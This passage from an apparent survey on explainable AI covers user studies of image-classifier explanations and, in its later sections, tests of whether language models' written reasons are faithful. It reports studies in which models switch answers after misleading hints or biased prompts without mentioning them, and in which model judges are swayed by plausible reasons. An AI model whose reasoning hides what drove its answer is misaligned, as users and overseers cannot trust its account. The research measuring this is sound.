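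A successful correction shows that the second step responds sensibly to a concept's score. One of Koh's jointly trained models, with a very small $\lambda$, failed this test by performing slightly worse when given the true concepts. So the test can detect some models whose scores don't match the concepts they are named after.

Correcting a concept's score can't show where the score came from, because the correction replaces the output of the first step. When Koh and colleagues replaced all the concepts, independent training gave the best results, as expected, because its second step had learned from true concepts. Yet Margeloiu and colleagues found that an independently trained model's "wing pattern" heatmap still covered the whole bird. In the two-feature example, raising the score for "magistrate" would reliably increase the model's confidence in "cardinal".

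Alshami and colleagues combine leakage, heatmap location and how distinctly each concept unit matches its label into an "intervention risk" score. They present it as a rule of thumb, and it involves no corrections, so it can't replace either kind of test. To find out whether a model uses a concept, someone has to change the crest in the picture and check whether the "crest" score changes, then change that score and check whether the predicted species changes.

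## Do explanations help people predict or correct a classifier?

Changing the crest in a photograph can show whether a concept model uses its "crest" score, but not whether the score helps a birdwatcher. A faithful explanation can still be too complicated to follow or leave out what the person needed to know. Testing whether explanations help people requires experiments with people, and the survey by Suh and colleagues suggests that few papers include them.

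*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) reviewed 97 papers that tested explanations on people. Explanations generally made people feel that they understood the model better, but had mixed effects on their scores when that understanding was tested. A questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a task in which people use the explanation.

### Predicting, checking and deciding

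In forward simulation, people guess what a classifier will answer. This is the most direct test of whether they understand it well enough to predict its answers.

Testing whether explanations help people predict a classifier's answers is also easy to get wrong. An accurate classifier usually identifies a bird correctly, so anyone who knows birds can predict most of its answers without an explanation. To avoid this problem, researchers include many of the classifier's mistakes or choose a task that participants can't do themselves. The explanation can also reveal the classifier's answer, as the class numbers beside ProtoPNet's prototypes did in the experiment by Davoodi and colleagues. Some researchers therefore show explanations only in a training phase before the test, so that participants have to learn something that applies to new images.

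In another kind of experiment, people use explanations to tell the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. This tests whether an explanation can work as a safeguard. It is a weaker test of whether people understand the classifier, because they could learn that a scattered heatmap usually means a mistake without knowing how the classifier works.

The last kind measures the joint accuracy of a person and a classifier. The person sees the classifier's answer, with or without an explanation, and makes the final decision. This is closest to how a hospital would use a classifier, but the result depends on the person's skill and how much they trust the classifier.

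Suppose a classifier diagnoses 80 of 100 X-rays correctly, and a doctor who sees no explanations accepts every answer. With explanations, the doctor rejects half of the 20 wrong answers and corrects seven of those ten. But the doctor also rejects a tenth of the 80 right answers and gets those eight cases wrong. The doctor ends up with 80 − 8 + 7 = 79 correct diagnoses, one fewer than without explanations, even though the explanations helped the doctor catch half of the classifier's mistakes.

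### How accurate does the highlighting have to be?

Most explanation metrics measure faithfulness, on the assumption that people will understand a classifier better if its explanations are more faithful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by making explanations wrong by a known amount.

Their 200 participants saw line plots of made-up time series rather than images, because people can often work out what is in a photograph however bad the heatmap is. Each series had 200 measurements. The team generated a random walk, then added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) lasting 30 time points at a random position. The random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so nobody could tell by eye which one determined the class.

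A coloured band showed which part of the line the AI had supposedly used. There was no real AI, and the "AI's answer" was the class the researchers had built in, so they knew the correct explanation exactly. They then shifted the band left or right so that, depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it fell on the true peak or valley. The band didn't reveal the answer, because it marked where to look but not whether the line went up or down there.

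Participants practised on 20 lines, seeing the AI's answer after each guess. They then predicted its answers for another 20 lines without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Correct share of the highlighting | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
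| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower with 70% or 55% correct highlighting than with fully correct highlighting. Going from 70% to 55% made almost no difference, and the team could rule out a drop of ten points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This uncertainty matters because Baer and colleagues think differences of this size are plausible between real explanation methods.

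In the group with perfect explanations, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many of the others were close to guessing, a split that the averages don't show. Nobody in the 70% and 55% groups got more than 15 right. Less accurate highlighting mostly reduced the number of people who worked out what to do.

A band at 70% was almost useless, which is surprising because it still covered 21 of the 30 time points that mattered. Someone who already knew to look for a peak or a valley could probably still have used it. The shifted bands may have hindered participants mainly during practice, by making the rule harder to discover. The practice results fit this, because only the group with fully correct highlighting rose clearly above chance, and it did so by the seventh line. A radiologist who already knows what a tumour looks like might therefore tolerate more error in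 the highlighting than these participants did.

Good predictions weren't always a sign of understanding. Of the 23 people who did well with perfect explanations, only 12 could say that the AI used peaks and valleys. Nine described some other pattern and two found none, though some of these 11 may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured band, not the line under it.

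People's own ratings were not very informative either. In the group with perfect explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% of the 70% group and 37% of the 55% group, who did barely better than chance.

Baer and colleagues gave every group some kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a badly placed band is worse than no band. It also tested only one kind of error, a slightly misplaced highlight, whereas a real heatmap can be noisy or miss the important part completely. Within those limits, it is the clearest evidence available that faithfulness matters to people but isn't enough on its own.

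### Huskies, leaves and ImageNet

Experiments with real classifiers and photographs have found that the same heatmap method can be very useful for one task and useless for another. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online. Participants studied photographs with the classifier's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for new photographs without any explanation. They did this over three sessions, and the researchers compared their accuracy with that of people who had trained without explanations:

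$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without explanations}}$$

A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference. One group saw a sham explanation unrelated to the classifier, a map of the visually striking parts of the photograph.

There were three tasks. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, like the one Ribeiro and colleagues had used. Another identified leaves, which most people can't do. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong. These are the utilities, combined over the three sessions:

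| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the second session of the husky task, accuracy was 86% with Grad-CAM and 66% without explanations. The sham map produced no comparable improvement, so people must have learned something from the content of the heatmaps. But on ImageNet, where the aim was to understand the classifier's mistakes, no method helped, and Grad-CAM had the lowest score.

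The likely reason is that a heatmap shows where the classifier looked but not what it saw there. On the husky task, location was enough, since a heatmap over the snow shows that the classifier relies on the snow. When a classifier has to tell two kinds of dog apart, the heatmap may fall on the dog whether the classifier is right or wrong. In some support of this explanation, Colin and colleagues found that the usefulness of heatmaps seemed to depend on how complex they were and how hard it was to identify what in the highlighted area drove the decision.

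None of the faithfulness metrics they tried predicted which methods would help people. They call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall, although Grad-CAM's average over the three tasks is slightly higher. With about 30 people for each method and task, the ranking of the top few methods could easily be due to chance.

### A rule short enough to learn

An explicit rule should do better than a heatmap if heatmaps fail because they show only where to look. *AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) turns a vision transformer's decision about one class into a scorecard. On the school bus card, roof signs and yellow panels earn four points each if they cover enough of the photograph, and wheels earn two. A photograph needs at least five points to count as a school bus. One photograph of a bus scored 14, and one of an ambulance scored two. Across 20 random ImageNet classes, the cards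 matched the transformer's answers an average of 98.4% of the time, with yes and no answers given equal weight.

The team also tested the scorecards on 30 volunteers. For each of three models (prairie chicken, beagle and school bus), participants studied the scorecard and six solved examples, then predicted the model's answer for eight new photographs. Nobody told them what object the model was meant to detect. Guessing would score 50%, and applying the scorecards perfectly would score 87.5%.

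Participants averaged 60.4% (95% confidence interval 56.1% to 64.7%), which is better than chance but far below the score possible with the cards. They did best on the beagle, at 65.0%, and their score of 56.7% on the prairie chicken was not significantly above chance.

The breakdown by type of photograph makes the result look weaker still. Participants correctly predicted the model's response to 79.3% of photographs that showed the target object. On the 12 photographs that the model rejected, they said "yes" 54.4% of the time, which is slightly worse than chance. Someone who ignored the points and said "yes" to anything that looked like the examples would produce much the same pattern.

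For three of the photographs, the scorecard's answer was "yes" and the model's was "no". Participants agreed with the model on only 30.0% of these, and Tredowicz and colleagues conclude that they followed the scorecard. They may have, but these photographs were also look-alikes of the target, and participants answered "yes" to 64.9% of all the photographs, so they might have answered "yes" to these without the scorecard. A comparison group that saw the solved examples without the scorecard would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the study didn't have one.

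The test was short and hard, with many look-alikes, and people might do much better after an hour's practice. Still, the result suggests that a short rule isn't necessarily easy to use. Participants had to find the parts in a new photograph, judge how much of it the parts covered and add up the points, which is more work than it looks from the card. Their average confidence was 2.67 out of 5, so they seem to have known they might be wrong.

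### Convincing explanations for wrong answers

A doctor or a birdwatcher needs to know when to ignore a classifier more than they need to predict its output. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people do this, using nearly 1,000 participants and four methods: Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

In the agreement task, participants saw one answer with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the answer was right. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong answers convincing. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and had to pick the correct answer. The team removed the class names so participants couldn't simply choose the bird they recognised. Participants picked correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

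The 60% doesn't show by itself how much of the trust came from the explanations, since people might have believed many of the wrong answers without them. The distinction task is stronger evidence because it makes people compare explanations instead of just accepting one. Participants still liked having explanations, even though the explanations helped them so little. They said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate for them to prefer it.

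Other researchers have criticised the design of these tasks. ProtoTree's full tree for birds has 511 decision points, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so Kim and colleagues asked participants to make only the last two decisions. Colin and colleagues object that simplifying some methods makes the comparison unfair, because complexity is part of what makes an explanation hard to use. Davoodi and colleagues complain that HIVE hid ProtoPNet's similarity scores and sorted its prototypes by class, which isn't how the model reaches its answer. They also doubt that people can give reliable ratings on a fine scale. These are reasonable objections to how the methods were ranked, but they do little to show that the methods help people, and participants would probably have done worse with the full tree.

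The more recent pilot with IsoPartFormer, which adapted HIVE's tasks, got similar results.

### Do people decide better with an explanation?

A person may not understand a classifier but still make better decisions with its help. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had people work with a classifier on ImageNet photographs and on dog breeds. Heatmaps helped them no more than seeing the most similar photographs from the training set. On the dog breeds, which are harder to tell apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the classifier did alone.

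Scores on automatic metrics also correlated poorly with how well the human and the classifier did together. This result and Colin and colleagues' are the main evidence that functional metrics don't predict usefulness, but they are suggestive, not conclusive. Baer and colleagues point out that the methods in such studies differ in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness, and that their metric scores are often close together. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, people also often got the answer right when the heatmap was badly placed, presumably because they recognised the object themselves.

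Clearly wrong explanations seem to make people perform worse. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which people identified birds with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations lowered their accuracy, especially among non-experts. In another experiment, by Spitzer and colleagues, people classified architectural styles, and those who had seen incorrect written explanations did worse even when they later worked alone.

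The best overall estimate comes from a meta-analysis. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on classification tasks of many kinds, not only images. The effects are in standard deviations, so that different tasks can be compared:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{average accuracy with explanations} - \text{average accuracy without}}{\text{standard deviation between people}}$$

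| Comparison | Effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI, studies with a low risk of bias | 0.62 | 0.34 to 0.91 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If people's scores on a task had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 standard deviations would be about one percentage point. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's answer, and the explanation adds very little. The lowest-quality studies report the largest benefits, and the highest-quality studies show no significant benefit. The benefit did not differ significantly between feature attributions, similar examples and descriptions of what would change the answer.

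An average near zero can hide cases where explanations help a lot and cases where they hurt. Haag traced most of the variation between studies to five unusual results out of 68, and removing them barely changed the average.

The tasks may also have left explanations little room to help. Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, argues that researchers should work out how much an explanation could possibly help before they test it on anyone. A heatmap contains no information that isn't already in the photograph and the classifier, so a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from it. It can help ordinary people by drawing their attention to something they missed, but the size of the gain is limited by how much they were missing. If 95 of 100 photographs show cardinals, someone who always answers "cardinal" is right 95% of the time, so even a perfect explanation could raise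 their accuracy by at most five percentage points.

Hullman, Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun propose calculating this upper limit first, then estimating how much the photographs could add to what people already know. A null result would then be informative. Most of the experiments described here didn't include such a calculation, so some of the failures may be due to the task itself.

### Compared with what?

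Many experiments lack a good comparison group. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers on explainable AI that included user studies. Most of the studies were hard to reproduce, didn't discuss their limitations, and lacked either a baseline or placebo explanations. The participants and tasks usually had little in common with the people and situations the methods were meant for.

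A baseline shows how people do without explanations. A placebo explanation looks real but carries no information about the classifier, like the sham map in the husky experiment. Studies need this comparison because people may respond to having any explanation at all. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) proposes that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will make users more satisfied than no explanation. If so, a study that compares a new method only with no explanation is almost bound to find that users are more satisfied with the new method.

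Placebos matter less in studies of forward simulation, because a sham map shouldn't help anyone predict a classifier, and it didn't in Colin and colleagues' experiment. But they would be valuable in studies of joint accuracy, where an explanation could change people's decisions just by making the AI look more authoritative.

Pičulin and colleagues want fewer purely functional evaluations and more recognition for good user studies. The second may matter more, because adding a small, badly controlled user study to every paper wouldn't help much.

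### Explanations in the clinic

Medicine is where people most often say that explanations are essential, but about half of the studies on them in cancer imaging report no validation of the explanations. In *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024 and found that 193 reported some. Studies of mammography (77%) and ultrasound (72%) reported it more often than studies of CT (45%) and MRI (43%).

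The studies usually validated explanations by asking doctors whether the explanations looked reasonable, which tests only plausibility. Of the 193 studies, 104 relied mainly on feedback from experts or users, and another 74 combined several methods. Only ten relied on quantitative metrics, and these metrics often measured the accuracy of the predictions instead of the quality of the explanations. The researchers also rarely used what they learned to change the model.

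A plausible explanation may encourage people to over-rely on an AI, accepting wrong answers that they would have avoided on their own. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues reported a randomised experiment on this with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Some of the AI's answers came from a standard model and others from a deliberately biased one, which for example overestimated pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps on the X-rays.

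| AI support | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard model raised it, and the heatmaps didn't prevent the drop. The difference of about two points between the last two rows was not statistically significant. The study used written cases in an online survey. Clinicians with a real patient might be more careful, but they might also be busier.

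Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that doctors shouldn't expect such explanations to protect individual patients. In their example, even if a heatmap for pneumonia highlights the right part of the lung, the doctor can't tell whether the model responded to signs of infection, the outline of the heart, or some quirk of the X-ray machine. The doctor will tend to assume that the model responded to what a doctor would have noticed. They recommended thorough testing on patients from different hospitals instead, much as medicine accepts drugs that work in trials before anyone fully understands how. They still thought explanations could help developers find faults in a model.

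Sandeep Reddy defended explainability in the same journal the following year. One argument for it is that validation can miss a problem that is found when somebody looks inside the model. For example, the lung cancer network Sybil had done well in validation before an audit showed that it responded to chest electrodes. However, the auditors found this by altering the scans, which is closer to what Ghassemi and colleagues would allow developers to do than to showing a busy radiologist a heatmap.

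Another argument for explanations is that a doctor who is liable for a decision may refuse to rely on an answer without reasons, however accurate the system is on average. The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. This is a fair reason to want explanations, but an unfaithful explanation that reassures a doctor only makes the decision easier to defend.

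These experiments support Ghassemi and colleagues' position on decisions for individual patients more strongly than the opposing one, but the alternative they propose is uncommon in practice. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a review that counted 717 AI radiology devices cleared for sale in the United States. The available documentation showed prospective testing for 33 of them and testing with a person in the loop for 56.

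## Can a classifier's written reasons be trusted?

Many classification tasks now go to language models, or to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Given a photograph of a bird, a vision-language model can name the species and give a reason in ordinary sentences. The model writes the reason as it writes any other text, by predicting likely words, so Lipton's warning that a sensible-sounding reason may not describe the decision applies here too. Some models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The label can then depend on the reasoning, but also on things the reasoning leaves out.

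### Testing a sentence about a cardinal

Suppose a model labels a photograph "northern cardinal" and adds, "The bird has a pointed crest and a black face. The snow is irrelevant." Researchers can test this reason in four ways:

1. They edit the photograph to give the bird a smooth red head. If the crest and black face produced the label, it should change.
2. They replace the snow with grass. The label should stay the same.
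3. They add the sentence "A park ranger thinks this is a summer tanager." If the label changes to "summer tanager", the new reason should mention the ranger.
4. They give the reason to another person or model, who predicts the labels of new photographs. The predictions should be better than those of someone who saw only the first label.

An accurate reason can fail the first test, because the red body might be enough for the label without the crest. The second test is more decisive, because a single changed label refutes the claim that snow is irrelevant. The hint in the third test should point to a wrong answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) explains that a model that gives the right answer after a correct hint might have given it without the hint.

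Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) automate the first two tests in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. A language model splits a draft explanation into separate claims, edits the input to test each one, and drops any claim that the results contradict. Their main experiments used game-playing programs, but the procedure also works for classifiers. They warn that the fourth test can mislead on familiar tasks, because a language model that already knows who tends to get heart disease can predict many of a heart disease classifier's labels without learning anything about the classifier.

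Other tests ask the model to rewrite the text or its own reason. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models edit a text to change the label they gave it, then checks whether the edits were minimal and changed words that people consider evidence. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* includes a test in which the model rewrites its reason to support a different label, then classifies the original text again with the new reason beside it. If the label changes to match the new reason, the original reason counts as faithful.

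That last test is weak, because a model may follow any answer given in its input. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) gave the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B misleading hints about the colours of objects in 50 photographs. When they also supplied the reasoning it had written without hints, it got 30 right. When they supplied only its earlier answers, it got 38 right, and when they supplied the reasoning with the answers removed, it got one right. Supplying an answer can therefore be enough to change the label. The result doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless, because removing the answers left mostly generic text.

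### From highlighted words to written reasons

Researchers were asking whether a classifier's explanations could be trusted before models could write out their reasons. ERASER, a benchmark that Jay DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, brought together text datasets in which people had marked the words that justified each label. It compared those words with the ones selected by a classifier's explanation. Agreement with people measures only plausibility, so ERASER also used sufficiency and comprehensiveness to test faithfulness.

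A related dispute concerns whether attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each word contributes to a step of the network's calculation, explain its predictions. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that they often don't, because very different weights could leave the prediction almost unchanged. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that the existence of alternative weights doesn't make the actual ones a bad explanation, and that the answer depends on what "explanation" means. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) still calls the matter contested. It tested the heatmaps of medical vision-language models in three ways, including whether covering the highlighted patches changed the output. Every one of these models failed at least one test, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three.

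In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. The biases changed the models' answers, but the models justified the new answers in their written reasoning without mentioning the biases.

### Covering what the reason names

Most systems that write reasons for medical images learn from reasons that doctors wrote. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, object that such a system learns to sound like a doctor whatever the classifier did. WeNLEX writes reasons for a separate chest X-ray classifier and needs only five doctor-written examples per diagnosis, which keep its style plausible. To encourage faithfulness, its training turns each reason into a rough image and runs the classifier on it. The classifier should respond much as it did to the original X-ray. (The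 image comes from the numbers behind the sentence, not from the words, so those numbers could carry information that the reader never sees.)

The team then ran a version of the first test. CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays, read each reason and drew boxes around the finding it named. The team covered the boxes and ran the classifier again. CheXagent also stood in for a human reader by predicting the classifier's labels. These are the results for a classifier trained before WeNLEX:

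| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Decisions that changed after covering the named finding | 91.5% |
| Match with the evidence the classifier had predicted (F1, out of 100) | 9.4 |
| CheXagent's accuracy from the X-ray alone | 82.5% |
| CheXagent's accuracy from the reason alone | 90.5% |
| CheXagent's accuracy from both | 88.8% |
| Similarity to doctors' reasons (out of 100) | 47.4 |

The 91.5% is less impressive than it looks, because a system trained to imitate doctors' reasons scored 97.6% even though it was explaining a different classifier. An alternative version of WeNLEX, whose sentences were far more repetitive, scored 94.7%. How well a reason fits the particular patient therefore seems to have little effect on its score. Rio-Torto and colleagues do not report what happens when a random region of the same size is covered, so the classifier may simply respond badly to any covered patch,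 as the breast scan classifier seemed to.

The test also depends on CheXagent drawing the box in the right place. If it doesn't, the result reflects CheXagent's error more than the reason itself. CheXagent could also ignore everything in the sentence except the name of the diagnosis and still draw a reasonable box.

The simulatability figures have a similar weakness, because a reason that names the diagnosis reveals the label. When the team trained WeNLEX to write for lay readers, CheXagent's accuracy from the reason alone fell to 64.4%, while covering the boxes still changed 91.4% of decisions. The very low evidence score indicates that the reasons often named the wrong evidence, though the score gives rare findings the same weight as common ones, which probably lowers it. The similarity score covers only the 128 of 1,038 reasons for which both the diagnosis and the evidence were correct.

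### How often do models mention the hint?

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards a wrong option, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a supposed answer key. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. A second procedure made the same judgement by combining keyword rules with a vote by three other language models.

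The table shows eight of the models. The last two columns only count hint-related words, so they are rougher.

| Model | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (second procedure) | Hint words in the reasoning | Hint words in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
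| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The gap between the reasoning and the final answer matters most to users, who often see only the answer. Someone reading GPT-OSS-120B's answers would never have learned about the hints. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that the answers were short because the models only had to choose an option.

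The rates also depend heavily on the hint and the judge. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that they had previously chosen the same answer. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by one judging procedure and first by the other. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues had reported rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is higher, probably because of more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possibly updates to the model.

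A model can also mention a hint and follow it anyway. Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of 50 polygons, all of which it had identified correctly without hints. When they added a mark to the image endorsing a wrong answer, the model followed it 44 times, without mentioning it in 40 of those cases. When they also added a sentence endorsing the same answer, the model followed the hints 49 times, and only six of its reasons mentioned neither hint. The model thus disclosed hints more often but also gave more wrong answers. In 35 of the 49 cases, the reason mentioned the sentence but not the mark, so a reader relying on the reason alone would not have known that the mark was there.

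They also tested small current models with both hints at once, again using only questions that each model had answered correctly without them:

| Task | Model | Followed the hints | Followed without mentioning either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a polygon | GPT-6 Luna | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| Colour of a polygon | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| Colour of a polygon | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20 of 42 | 0 |
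| Art style or visual similarity | GPT-6 Luna | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| Art style or visual similarity | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| Colour of an object in a photograph | GPT-6 Luna | 0 of 48 | 0 |
| Colour of an object in a photograph | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 49 | 0 |

The samples are too small to rank the models, but the differences between tasks are clear. GPT-6 Luna never followed the hints about objects in photographs, but when it had to compare images, it nearly always followed the hints without mentioning them.

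### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses an unfaithful reason with an incomplete one. A few sentences can't include everything that affected a huge calculation. If a model leaves out the hint only for lack of space, it should mention the hint in some of its attempts. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts was close to 90%. The chance stayed below 50% for two other small models, and more attempts hardly raised it when the hint was hidden in the formatting. A user normally gets only one reason, so the argument is a better defence of the model than of the reason that user reads.

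Their stronger evidence concerns whether the reasoning carries the hint's effect. Let $x$ be the question without the hint, $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it, and $c_h$ the reasoning it writes when the hint is present. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the effect that passes through the reasoning is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

For the professor hint, this was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. In the bird example, the ranger's opinion might lead the model to write that the crest looks flat, and that sentence would push it towards "summer tanager" even after someone deleted the opinion. So the reasoning helped determine the answer rather than just justifying a decision already made. But a birdwatcher who read it wouldn't learn that the ranger had influenced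 the answer, which seems a serious fault in an explanation even if "unfaithful" is the wrong word.

### Can another model be the judge?

Almost all of these results rely on language models to read the reasons, because paying people to read thousands of them is expensive. For the narrow job of spotting whether a reason mentions a hint, a model can do well. The judge that Rahimiakbar and colleagues used matched the human labels on 112 of 113 judgements. But the smaller judge in the work by Zaman and Srivastava was right only 36% of the time when it reported a mention, and it found only 31% of the real ones. (Their comparisons with other faithfulness tests held up when they used only reasons that contained none of the hint's words.)

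Judging whether a reason is good is harder. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to judge whether reasons were grounded in an image. Of the 247 reasons the model accepted, a majority of human raters also accepted 238, but the model rejected 33 others that people accepted. It cost about one thirty-fifth as much as human rating. Results were worse when the task was classifying the outcomes of human rights cases. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared language models with one legal expert on only 30 documents and found mostly fair agreement. The models' judgments also often differed from one another.

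A model that judges whether answers are correct may accept more wrong ones when it is also given reasons for them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models as judges of proposed answers to questions about medical images, charts and photographs. The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when given no reasons, 29.7% when given a short justification, and 28.6% when given step-by-step reasoning. They also rejected fewer right answers, so reasons made them more likely to accept any answer, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Generic text that looked like a reason didn't have this effect. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when given reasons.

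The HIVE experiments found a similar weakness in people, but a model that shares this weakness can't guard against it. It makes more sense to use a model where researchers can check its answer against something other than the written reason. For example, a model can predict a classifier's next label, and researchers can then run the classifier to see whether the prediction was right.

### Useful without being faithful

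An unfaithful reason can still help someone check an answer. If the reason given for a bird's label mentions a crest, a birdwatcher can look for one, whether or not the crest influenced the classifier's choice.

Reasons can also help with prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding from a short description whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted the label for a similar case that differed in at most two features, with and without the original model's reason. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reason delivered:

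$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the reason} - \text{accuracy without it}}{1 - \text{accuracy without it}}$$

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which eliminated 35% of the errors. The reduction in errors was 28% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 11% for Qwen 3 0.6B. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs a similar test with both people and models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too. The benefit may not extend beyond classification, since *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that untrained models' explanations did not help on open-ended prompts.

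An experiment by Mayne and colleagues suggests that most of this gain does not measure faithfulness, although they treat it as if it does. They replaced each reason with one that a model from another family, such as Claude instead of GPT, had written for the same answer. The gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so roughly nine tenths of it remained, even though the new reasons came from a model with no access to the first model's workings. Those reasons presumably helped because different models classify patients in similar ways. The small drop is evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions.

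Some reasons made prediction worse. Between 5% and 15% of reasons led all five predictors to the wrong label, and the figure for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%. In one of the tasks, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, giving as its reason the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

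## Must an interpretable classifier be less accurate?

A model's written reason can mislead because the model itself is still too complicated to read. A short list of rules avoids this problem because the rules are the entire calculation. Much of the work on heatmaps and written reasons depends on the belief that readable classifiers are not always as accurate as other classifiers, since there would otherwise be little need for post-hoc explanations.

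There is a simple argument for that belief. Readable classifiers are a small part, $F_{\text{simple}}$, of the set $F$ of all classifiers that someone could train. The best member of the part can't beat the best member of the whole, so if $\hat L(f)$ is the error of classifier $f$ on the training data,

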